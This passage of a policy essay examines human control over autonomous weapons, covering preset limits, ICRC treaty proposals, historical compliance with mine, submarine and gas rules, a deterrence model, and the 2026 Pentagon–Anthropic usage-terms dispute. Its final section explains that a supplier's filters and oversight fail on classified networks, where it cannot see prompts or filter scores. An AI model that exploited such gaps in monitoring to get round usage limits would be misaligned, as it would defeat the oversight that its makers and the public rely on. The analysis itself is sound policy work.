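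Carey's narrower claim, that approval of each attack cannot be the main safeguard where the enemy jams links and attacks in large numbers, is more convincing. This is already true of interception over Ukrainian cities, and it will be true of more ground attacks if the Russian tests succeed. But he goes too far in calling a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". A pilot who refuses to lock on to a school bus has saved the people in it, whatever happens where jamming is heavier. The safeguard does harm only if commanders rely on it where it no longer works, or use a pilot's hurried approval to avoid responsibility.

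Governments can also promise human control in speeches while preparing to drop it. Carey quotes Britain's armed forces minister, who said there "must be a human in the loop" but also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". If jamming is enough reason to remove the human, the enemy can decide when human control applies.

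## Can human control be exercised before the attack?

A commander who cannot approve each attack can still decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and when it must shut down. Warship crews have long set such limits, and several proposals would extend them to drones. The proposals differ mainly in how tight the limits must be.

### How Aegis commanders choose in advance

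Crews control Aegis, a warship's radar, command and weapons software, partly through "doctrine statements". Each statement specifies conditions and the action that Aegis takes automatically when a tracked object meets them. A hypothetical statement might make Aegis fire at anything that approaches below 30 metres, at more than 250 metres per second, without identifying itself as friendly. An anti-ship missile would meet these conditions, but a climbing airliner would not, even if a frightened crew had misread its altitude, as happened on the Vincennes.

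Commanders can set different levels of autonomy for different threats. For instance, they can let Aegis fire at low-flying missiles by itself but require approval before it fires at aircraft. The Ship Self-Defense System, a separate Navy system, offers a simpler choice. It either recommends engagements to operators or, in automatic mode, fires, jams or launches decoys without them, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

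Michael Carey argues in his Lieber Institute article that choosing such a program is an act of human judgment, because the commander does it deliberately, at human speed and on the record. But a badly written condition will cause the same mistake every time something meets it. People had also set the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles in advance, and the British Tornado met them.

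Carey doubts that choosing a program gives humans enough control over attack drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew to change its settings. A drone may need different settings from one block to the next, and jamming may prevent anyone from sending them.

### Carey's map

Carey would therefore tie the drone's freedom to a map that it carries with it. The scheme has five steps:

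1. Testers give each weapon a certified rating for each program it can run, such as attacking tanks by itself. The rating expresses how confident they are that it will run that program correctly.
2. The commander divides the operating area into cells and gives each a risk class. A cell with no civilians or friendly troops is low-risk, while one with a hospital is not.
3. The risk class sets a ceiling on autonomy. In a low-risk cell, a suitably rated weapon may attack a defined type of target alone. In the hospital's cell it needs a higher rating, or else direct human control.
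4. The commander activates each cell for a limited time.
5. When the time runs out or the weapon crosses a boundary, it falls back to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

In the last step, Carey presumably means that a drone should be disarmed when it leaves the area it has instructions for, since he also wants drones to change programs as they pass from cell to cell. Read literally, the step would disarm a drone at the first boundary it crossed.

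Armies already use parts of this system. They mark no-fire areas on maps, and for set periods they activate "kill boxes", where forces may attack more freely. Carey adds a limit on what the machine may decide alone in each place.

### One flight over three places

Carey mentions a drone that crosses a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory on one flight. In an example with invented figures, the drone takes off at 14:00 and flies at 100 kilometres an hour. Its rating allows it to attack tanks on its own only in low-risk cells. Jamming soon cuts its link.

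At about 14:02 the drone reaches the village, 4 to 6 kilometres from the launch site. The ceiling there requires direct human control, which nobody can exercise without a link, so the drone must pass over even a real enemy tank. At about 14:05 it crosses the platoon's position under the same restriction, which keeps it from attacking the platoon's own vehicles. From 14:07 to 14:12 it crosses 8 kilometres of open ground, in a cell where it may attack a tank. The cell is active until 14:30, so if the drone is still circling then, it loses this permission.

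Although Carey calls approval of each attack "effectively dead", his map still requires it wherever civilians live, except for weapons with very high ratings. When jamming prevents approval, all other weapons may not attack there. This protects villagers well from the drone, but the enemy also learns that tanks are safer in villages. A commander who sees tanks gathering in a village will be tempted to classify it as abandoned.

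### The limits sought by the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants limits set in advance, but much tighter ones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that users of an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Before activating it, they must therefore judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it operates. Nobody could do that for a weapon that searches a province for a week. The ICRC wants a treaty that limits the area, duration and number of strikes, and confines these weapons to situations without civilians. Users must be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, or, where necessary, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

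The proposed limit on targets may be the most robust of these, because it depends least on fresh information. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank will still be a military object an hour after the weapon is launched, but a bus carrying soldiers is a military target only during that use, and its next passengers may be civilians.

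The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a request to talk. A commander cannot settle such questions at launch, before anyone knows whom the drone will find.

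The ban would not protect a tank's crew, even though they can also surrender. It follows the 1997 mine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. States first tried to make landmines safer with fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active, but most later decided that these measures were not enough for mines that target people. This is a discouraging precedent for preset limits, although a mine can stay dangerous for decades and a drone runs out of power.

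The July 2026 draft from the CCW talks leaves out the ban on targeting people. It also leaves out the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which earlier drafts included. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding both. Its wording would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

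### A graded scheme

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), reject a single standard for all weapons. They distinguish five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it.
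5. Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Normally a person would have to choose the target, as in the top two levels, but states could agree on exceptions. A person would only have to approve the target if people had identified it during planning, or if the attack was in a place such as a desert or the high seas and no civilians were present. For defences against incoming shells and rockets, it would be enough for a person to be able to stop the attack. Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn are harder to predict, which is a reason for more human control.

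Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the fifth level even for a weapon confined to a set area and time, unless those limits are so narrow that every target can be traced to a human choice. They accept a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves, since a person has in effect chosen those tanks. They would reject a missile that searches a kill box for any tank it can find.

The proposals lead to different results for a drone that has lost its link:

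| What the drone finds | Carey's map | Red Cross limits | Five-level scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on open ground, no civilians | May attack if rated and the cell is active | May attack within strict limits if it can disable itself | May not attack without approval |
| Soldiers on foot, no civilians | May attack if rated for such targets | May not attack | May not attack without approval |
| Tank in a village | May attack only with a higher rating | May not attack | May not attack unless a person chose the tank |

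The five-level scheme would rule out drones that search for targets on their own when jammed, but it would still allow ordinary terminal guidance, because the pilot selects the target before the link fails. Armies could therefore keep most of what they were using in Ukraine in 2025.

Britain accepted a similar restriction during a war. An early version of its Brimstone missile could only find targets for itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force ordered a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. The case shows that wartime commanders sometimes tighten control. But the Taliban could not seriously jam British weapons, so requiring human selection hampered Britain much less than it would hamper Ukraine.

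### Control without anyone watching

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, defends some weapons that nobody can watch or stop after launch. Wood argues that a person has meaningful control if they understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and set its limits accordingly.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent commander would keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks. Wood would rule out weapons that learn during a mission.

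Wood holds that the commander was still in control even if the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting also controls the grenade, even though he doesn't know for certain who else is inside.

Wood contrasts such weapons, which carry out a person's plan, with decision-support software that leads people to defer to the machine's plan. This contrast is the strongest part of the argument. An officer who approves a name from Lavender after 20 seconds is in the loop, but may exercise less judgment than a commander who has spent an hour planning where an anti-tank weapon is allowed to search.

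But Wood sets a very low standard for control. In Wood's view, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it criminally. If so, meaningful control does little to protect the people the bullets fall on, who depend on the shooter obeying the law. Wood explicitly assumes that users act in good faith. That is reasonable when asking whether a weapon could ever be used lawfully, but it leaves open whether the limits would hold in a war.

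### What war does to the limits

Civilians may enter a cell after the commander has classified it. Suppose the commander in the earlier example relied on images from 13:30 to classify the open ground as empty until 14:30. A person can walk 5 kilometres in that hour, so nobody on foot could arrive from the village 6 kilometres away, but a car could arrive in six minutes. Without continued observation, the classification is only a forecast, and a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a correction. The limit on targets still helps, because a drone that attacks only tanks should ignore the car, but it would not protect the passengers if they were passing a tank when the drone struck.

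The drone may also miscalculate its position. Suppose it loses satellite navigation at launch and its position error grows by 100 metres a minute. By 14:12 the error could be 1.2 kilometres. If the cell measures 8 by 3 kilometres, the drone would have to stay 1.2 kilometres from every edge to be sure of remaining inside, which leaves it only 14 per cent of the cell. Carey would withhold permission from any weapon whose error is too large for the cell. This works if the drone can estimate its error accurately. An enemy who sends false satellite signals, instead of jamming the real ones, may cause the drone to calculate the wrong position and report only a small error.

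Honest ratings would take a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that software picks a wrong target in no more than one case in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error. The trials would have to resemble the battlefield, and strictly speaking, each version retrained to keep up with new decoys would need its own rating. An army that needs the drones next week is unlikely to wait for that much testing, and the manufacturer has no reason to insist on it.

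Commanders will also be under pressure to enlarge the cells and extend their times, partly because a careful map takes a lot of work. Suppose a headquarters keeps 40 cells of one square kilometre active and renews each every half hour. At ten minutes per review, the reviews occupy about 13 people continuously. If it merges them into ten cells of four square kilometres and renews them hourly, fewer than two people can do the work, but each review covers four times the ground for twice as long.

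Carey expects AI to eventually classify cells better than people can, and would then welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as people still made the decisions. But an officer who must approve 80 machine-drafted cells an hour is in much the same position as one approving a list of proposed targets. An expiry time helps only if someone has to look at new evidence before renewing the cell. The entry for the Minab school would have been no safer if an officer had renewed it every month as a matter of routine.

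There is evidence that armies loosen preset limits. The ICRC notes that armies have typically used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where civilians were absent, and warns of a trend towards wider use. In Gaza, Israeli commanders reportedly raised the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill at the start of the war. Commanders could also enlarge the area in which an autonomous weapon may attack.

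Carey's scheme would at least leave a record of this. Each cell would have an author, an activation time and an expiry time, so investigators could ask why someone had classified a village as empty. The record might deter careless commanders, but not those whose superiors wanted the larger cell.

### Does this save human control or redefine it?

The best argument that preset limits preserve human control starts from the law, which places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC holds that the legal judgment on an autonomous weapon must come before activation. If meaningful control requires information, time and authority, a planner may well have more of each than a pilot. The planner can spend an hour with recent images, consult a lawyer and call off the mission, whereas the pilot may have a few seconds and a failing video link.

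One objection to relying on control before the attack is that the planner approves only a description of a target, and nobody may ever see the target itself. When a minister promises human control, people probably imagine someone who sees what the weapon is about to hit and can call off the strike. If preset limits are the only control, nobody is there to notice an ambulance or someone surrendering. The ICRC maintains that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. The law may require an army to use a weapon that a person can still stop, such as a fibre-optic drone where the cable is long enough, if this is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians.

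Which side is right depends on how tightly the commander limits the weapon's targets, area and time. A commander who sends a drone against tanks on two square kilometres of closely watched ground for ten minutes can foresee nearly everything it might hit. If the drone may attack any military vehicle across a whole district all day, the commander has set a general policy, and the drone selects the individual targets.

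A rule that only requires limits does not distinguish tight limits from loose ones. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the December 2025 draft from the CCW talks would confine autonomous weapons to "a defined perimeter", which can enclose a trench or a whole province. To keep preset control from becoming a formality, a rule would need maximum values for area, duration and number of strikes that a field commander could not raise alone.

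## Did states keep earlier weapons rules in wartime?

In 1907, governments wrote a time limit of this kind into a treaty on contact mines, which explode when any ship touches them, whether it is a battleship or a ferry. The navy that lays a mine chooses the place, but after that nobody approves the individual attack or can cancel it.

### The 1907 mine convention

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking boats after the fighting ended, and China told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that they had killed 500 to 600 of its people. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, Britain tried and failed to persuade Germany and Russia to give up mines altogether.

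The conference adopted restrictions instead, and the strictest dealt with loss of control. Article 1 of the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907, text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) required a drifting mine to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it stopped controlling it, and an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it broke loose. A modern equivalent would be a drone that must disarm itself within a fixed time of losing its control link.

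Other articles left navies a great deal of room:

- Article 2 forbade mining an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy needed only one other object to comply. France and Germany did not accept even this.
- Article 3 required navies to announce the danger zones when they stopped watching their mines, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit".
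- Article 6 told countries without suitable mines to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and set no deadline.
- Article 7 applied the convention only if every country fighting in the war had joined it.

Russia never joined the 1907 convention on automatic submarine contact mines (Plotnikov, 2025, *International Law on Naval Mines*). Bulgaria signed but did not ratify it (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, 1907). Since Russia fought in the First World War from the start, the convention did not formally bind any country in the war.

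### Mines in the First World War

Britain at first behaved roughly as if the convention applied. On 5 August 1914, Britain's first full day at war, the German ship Königin Luise laid mines in the North Sea before British warships sank it. One of those warships, HMS Amphion, struck a German mine the next day. Rickard (2007) records in *6 August 1914* that 148 of the crew and most of the German prisoners on board died.

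On 11 August 1914, the American ambassador in London, Walter Hines Page, passed on the Admiralty's assurance that Britain had laid no mines in navigable waters and would lay none, except at the entrances of ports it wished to defend (*The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*). But Britain also warned neutral ships that it considered itself "fully at liberty to adopt similar measures in self defence", according to a copy of the warning in *papers relating to maritime danger zones*.

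On 10 September 1914, Lord Wimborne told the House of Lords that the government regarded German mining of trade routes as "altogether out of harmony with the spirit of the Hague Convention" (Hansard, 1914). He had good reason to appeal to the convention's spirit, because its text prohibited very little of this mining.

After two months of restraint, the British government laid a minefield across the southern North Sea and publicly warned of it. In Hansard for 17 November, the government explained this as a response to German mines and submarines. The submarines would have been a reason to lay mines even if Germany had kept every rule, so the episode does not prove that Britain gave up its restraint only because Germany had.

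In late October, Germany mined the trade route north of Ireland, and Page reported that the liner Olympic had come dangerously close to the mines. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area in November. The U.S. State Department later reserved the right to challenge such measures, because no settled rule let a belligerent take over parts of the high seas. By mid-February 1915, Britain had counted 25 neutral ships reported destroyed by mines on the high seas.

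Britain eventually mined on a much larger scale. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Anti-access for Sea Control* describes how Britain laid minefields around the Heligoland Bight to trap German submarines near their bases. In 1918, American and British ships also laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway.

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concludes that both world wars amply showed that the 1907 rules on naval mines were inadequate. Navies did much of the damage without clearly breaking the rules, by relying on the exceptions and on the fact that some states had not joined the convention. The convention's most visible effect was probably that Britain announced its minefield, which let neutral captains avoid it.

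The rules still influenced later law. Plotnikov finds that British and American military manuals apply similar rules to all naval mines, including those that explode without contact, and suggests that some of these rules could also cover sea drones that use AI to pick out warships. Russia and Ukraine have both allegedly laid mines in the Black Sea since 2022. Plotnikov believes that Ukraine has complied, but has little evidence beyond official notices and reported accidents. Ukraine says that Russia captured some of its mines in 2014, so the make of a drifting mine may not show who laid it. Investigators will have the same difficulty with autonomous drones that both sides build from the same commercial parts.

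### Submarines and gas in the Second World War

The rules for submarines were much more precise. A treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, both signed in London, let a submarine sink a merchant ship only after taking the passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The requirement did not apply if the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States had accepted these rules by 1939, and the rules had no clause like Article 7 to release them.

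On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's commander had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship and acted against orders. Germany denied responsibility, then loosened its orders category by category over the following months. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which gave German commanders another reason not to surface. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

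After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had also ordered attacks without warning.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, held up much better in Europe. Both sides in the Second World War had large stocks of gas, but they did not use it on the battlefield there, apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents. Nazi Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps, so moral objections cannot explain why it did not use gas against enemy armies. Outside Europe, Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and Japan used gas in China, and neither victim could retaliate with gas.

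### Why the gas ban held and the submarine rules did not

Military value explains part of the difference. A submerged submarine is hard to find, but on the surface a single hit from a merchant ship's gun could disable it. A submarine that surfaced and waited for people to reach safety therefore lost most of its advantage. States lost less by giving up gas, because soldiers had masks, the wind could change, and an attacker's own troops had to cross the contaminated ground.

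Germany also had less to fear from retaliation at sea. Britain imported much of its food and almost all its oil by sea, while Germany depended far less on overseas shipping, so British submarines could not do it equal harm. Gas bombs, however, could have reached cities on both sides. In 1943 President Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did.

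To make that threat credible, the Allies kept gas close to the front. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas killed dozens of people. Neither side started a gas war in response, which suggests the restraint could survive at least one confusing incident.

Violations of the gas ban were easier to recognise than illegal sinkings. A gas attack on thousands of soldiers left casualties whose injuries showed what had happened. Survivors could report a sinking, but they could not settle whether it was illegal if the two sides disagreed about whether the ship had resisted or carried a gun. "No gas" was also a simpler rule to follow than one with several exceptions.

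Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, adds military culture to these explanations. He argues that the restraints leaders keep depend partly on what their military organisation considers its proper way of fighting. German submariners had prepared for a war on trade, whereas the British navy still regarded the battleship as its main weapon. Few generals on either side wanted gas in a war of movement. When Churchill asked in 1944 for a serious study of using gas against Germany, military advisers recommended against it. Culture explains the American decision of December 1941 less well, since US submarine crews had trained mainly to attack warships but switched to merchant ships at once.

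A rule requiring a live link until impact resembles the submarine rules on most of these points. It may make a drone useless where the enemy is jamming, and an outsider who sees the explosion cannot tell whether a person could have stopped it. States are more likely to keep a rule that a person must choose the target before the link fails, because terminal guidance preserves most of the drone's value to the army. That rule would still be much harder to monitor than a ban on gas.

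Military culture could favour supervision or undermine it. Pilots who see choosing targets as their job may resist giving it up. An organisation meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons, such as the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command, may come to see human approval as a delay.

### What the statistics show

Case histories can be selective, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many wars. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, James Morrow (2007) used a dataset on twentieth-century interstate wars that he built with Hyeran Jo. For each pair of enemies, it records how well each side kept the rules on each of nine subjects, including chemical and biological weapons, prisoners, civilians, bombing and conduct at sea. Morrow tested whether compliance varied with treaty ratification, democracy and the enemy's conduct.

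Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. This helps only if both sides comply at first, since a violation by one can lead the other to violate the treaty too. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and among the worst on the treatment of civilians.

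Ratification may not have caused the better conduct. A democracy that already intended to obey a rule would be more likely to ratify it, and the data would look much the same. Morrow regards ratification as a signal of intent, but it could still affect the war by changing what the enemy expects. New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War* uses game theory to explain that each side needs some shared understanding of how the other will behave in order to choose a strategy, and that a treaty can supply it. For this to work, according to Morrow (2009) in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the parties have to enforce the law on themselves, and they will do so only if they believe it is in their interest.

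*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) analysed all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed fewer civilians intentionally. This was true even among democracies and when both sides had signed. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars with expansive aims. The paper's explanation is that states attack civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or weaken the enemy's war production.

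The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Morrow rates compliance on nine subjects, while Valentino and colleagues examine the deliberate killing of civilians, where compliance is especially poor. A treaty could lead states to avoid using gas and treat prisoners better without affecting a government that believes it can win by starving a city. The two studies still disagree somewhat about how democracies treat civilians, and with so few interstate wars in a century, how researchers classify them can change the results a lot.

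Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, reports that compliance varies with how much scope individuals have to break a rule. This may be the most useful finding for human supervision. A gas attack normally needs orders, stocks and specialised units, so a government can prevent one fairly reliably, but any frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner. If the enemy cannot tell whether the soldier acted under orders, it may retaliate against a government that was trying to keep the rule.

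Supervision could fall into either category, depending on the weapon's design. If only the manufacturer can install software that selects targets, the government decides whether to give up supervision, much as it decides whether to use gas. If each pilot can turn on an autonomous mode in the field, thousands of people can break the rule, and their commanders may not find out.

### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

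Several European governments have recently dropped weapons rules without being at war. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the 1997 mine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the growing threat from Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine.

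They did this lawfully, by giving six months' notice. Ukraine could not, because a country that is at war when the notice period ends remains bound by the mine treaty until the war is over. This rule was meant to stop countries from leaving under the pressure of war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, claiming freedom from its obligations without withdrawing. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

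These decisions weaken the case that a treaty will hold without the main military powers. More than 150 countries still belong to the mine treaty, but most of them can give up these mines at little risk because no large army threatens their borders. The countries that left did so when keeping the rule began to look dangerous. However, Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so a dangerous neighbour does not make withdrawal inevitable.

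States negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same choice as those that negotiated the mine treaty. If Russia and the United States are included, they will probably insist on loose wording. A treaty without them may give its members strict rules but no promise from the enemy they are most worried about.

### When restraint pays

A simple model shows when fear of retaliation is enough to keep a rule. Suppose two armies have promised that a person will choose every target. The war runs in rounds of, say, a month. An army that cheats in one round gains *g*, perhaps because its drones get through the jamming. The other side detects the cheating with probability *q*. If it does, the agreement collapses and both sides lose *c* in every later round.

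Future losses count for less than present gains, so the model multiplies those losses by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. An army that expects a long war has a high *d*, while one that fears defeat within weeks has a low *d* because it may not survive to suffer the later losses.

The expected loss from cheating is *q* × (*cd* + *cd*² + *cd*³ + …), which equals *q·c·d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore holds if

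*g* ≤ *q·c·d*/(1 − *d*).

An army that plans to keep cheating until the enemy notices faces the same threshold, because each violation carries the same risk and the same gain.

With *g* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9, the later losses add up to 4.5, so the probability of detection must be at least 0.22 to deter an army from taking the gain of 1. If *d* falls to 0.5, the later losses add up to only 0.5, and even certain detection would not deter it. The table adds two variations.

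| Situation | *g* | *c* | *d* | Lowest *q* that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long war | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Long war, larger gain from cheating | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Fear of defeat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Fear of defeat, severe retaliation | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The last row may help explain why Germany did not use gas in 1945. Germany was close to defeat and had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but the Allies controlled the air and could have retaliated heavily. The same reasoning fits what happened to the submarine rules, since Germany gained a lot from breaking them and had little to fear in return. But the numbers are invented, and one could choose others after the fact to fit almost any outcome.

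False accusations make restraint harder to sustain, because a side gains less by keeping to the agreement if it may be blamed anyway. If the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in each round because one army wrongly accuses the other, even when both comply, the lowest sufficient *q* in the first row rises from 0.22 to about 0.37. Such a mistake could easily happen when a drone's link fails after the pilot has chosen a target, since the drone may appear to have chosen the target itself.

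The model also treats each army as a single decision-maker, although a unit may break the rules against orders. It gives both sides the same gains and losses, and it leaves out allies, neutral countries and courts, which can punish a violation even when the enemy can't. Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, for example, so it might fear its partners' reaction more than Russia's. The model assumes that a broken agreement never recovers. In practice, the sides could respond to a small violation with a small penalty and then return to the rule.

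### "They will do it anyway"

Supporters of automation often argue that their own side must let weapons choose targets because the enemy will. The model gives this argument some support. Automation is hard to detect, because a drone looks the same whether a person or its software picked the target. States fighting for survival also give little weight to the future. If the enemy is certain to automate regardless, a state cannot secure the enemy's restraint by keeping its own.

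But "will" is a prediction, and acting on it can make it come true. Two armies that would both prefer to keep a person in charge may each automate because each expects the other to. In the model, mutual restraint and mutual cheating can both be stable under the same numbers, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. Britain at least waited to see German mines before it laid its own outside home waters. A government today could likewise say what evidence of enemy conduct would change its policy, instead of treating a forecast as evidence.

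Ukrainian experts have examined the code of Russian drones that apparently chose what to attack, although it is unclear how many such drones Russia uses. Ukraine therefore has a better case for responding than an army that has only read about a rival's plans. But it need not respond with the same kind of weapon. A better jammer or interceptor may protect more people than a drone that searches for targets on its own.

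The argument also assumes that supervision helps only the enemy. An army loses its own people when an unsupervised weapon mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did, and it wastes ammunition when a drone attacks a decoy. Suppose the army gains 1 from the speed of automation but loses 0.4 from such errors. The net gain is then 0.6, and in the long-war example the lowest sufficient *q* drops from 0.22 to 0.13. If the losses from errors exceed the gain from speed, the army should keep supervision whatever the enemy does.

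The law limits how far an enemy's behaviour can excuse a state's own. Much of the law of war once depended on reciprocity. Watts (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, traces the existing rules to ones that depended on reciprocity, and argues that it still strongly influences how states interpret them. Peeler (2016), in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, likewise describes replies in kind as historically central to this law. Article 7 of the mine convention was an extreme case of such dependence. But the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants no longer lapses when the enemy ignores it. A government whose enemy automates may be free to withdraw a policy that a person approves each attack, but it still may not use a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians.

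A government can also prepare to automate without doing so, just as the European powers kept stocks of gas for retaliation but did not use them. An army could develop an autonomous mode and keep it locked until a senior official releases it for a defined purpose, such as shooting down incoming drones. The comparison is imperfect, though. Armies had to move gas shells to the front and hand out protective equipment, which the enemy might have noticed, while unlocking software may take only minutes. An enemy who knows the mode exists also has reason to assume it is already on.

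None of these replies would persuade an army that is losing because its communication links are jammed. Perhaps they shouldn't always, since autonomous interceptors may be the only way to stop a mass attack on a city. But the case for interceptors doesn't excuse drones that hunt people on the ground, because an enemy's use of one autonomous weapon doesn't justify every other kind.

Governments need to make these distinctions before a war. *Order within anarchy* finds that violations tend to occur early, which fits the minelaying of August 1914, the sinking of the Athenia and the American order after Pearl Harbor. In the first days, each side knows little about how the other will behave and relies on its existing orders and training. If an army issues drones with the autonomous mode unlocked, its crews may stop supervising them before anyone has checked whether the enemy has done the same.

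## Can AI companies enforce limits on military use?

An army that buys AI from a private company may have to accept the company's terms for how it may be used. If those terms forbid letting the model choose and attack targets by itself, a person would have to stay in charge even after the government loosened its own rules. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fought over such a term, and two courts have since reached opposite results.

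### How usage terms are meant to work

The simplest method is a contract clause. The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes, and the company can end the contract or sue if it learns of a breach.

Developers can also train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon. The model keeps this training wherever it is deployed, so nobody has to monitor how people use it. But the model can judge a request only from its input. If a program sends Claude an aerial image and asks whether it shows a tank, the request may not show whether an analyst will review the answer or a drone will fire based on it.

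A filter is separate software that scans requests and answers and may block them. It is most useful to the company when it runs on the company's own servers, where staff can see what it catches. The company could also place employees with security clearances alongside the users. These employees might see how people use the model, but secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell, possibly even inside the company.

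Once a model runs on a classified network, the supplier loses most of these tools. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, or change or shut down a model it has delivered. A filter gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In the order, Judge Rita Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual.

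Any refusals that Anthropic has trained into Claude Gov keep working on the Pentagon's systems. To change them, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic therefore cannot change the version already in use.

### From the 2025 contract to the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military work were looser than those for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security risk at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force,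 after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bars. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

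Neither American law nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 forbids autonomous weapons, so the demand for "any lawful use" covered them. Anthropic's term ruled them out, which is why it mattered to both sides.

A meeting in December 2025 made the negotiations worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Michael later described this as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage terms. Still, the worry is reasonable in urgent cases, since an air-defence crew with 12 seconds to decide has no time to call the company. The two sides could have agreed on exceptions for missile defence in advance.

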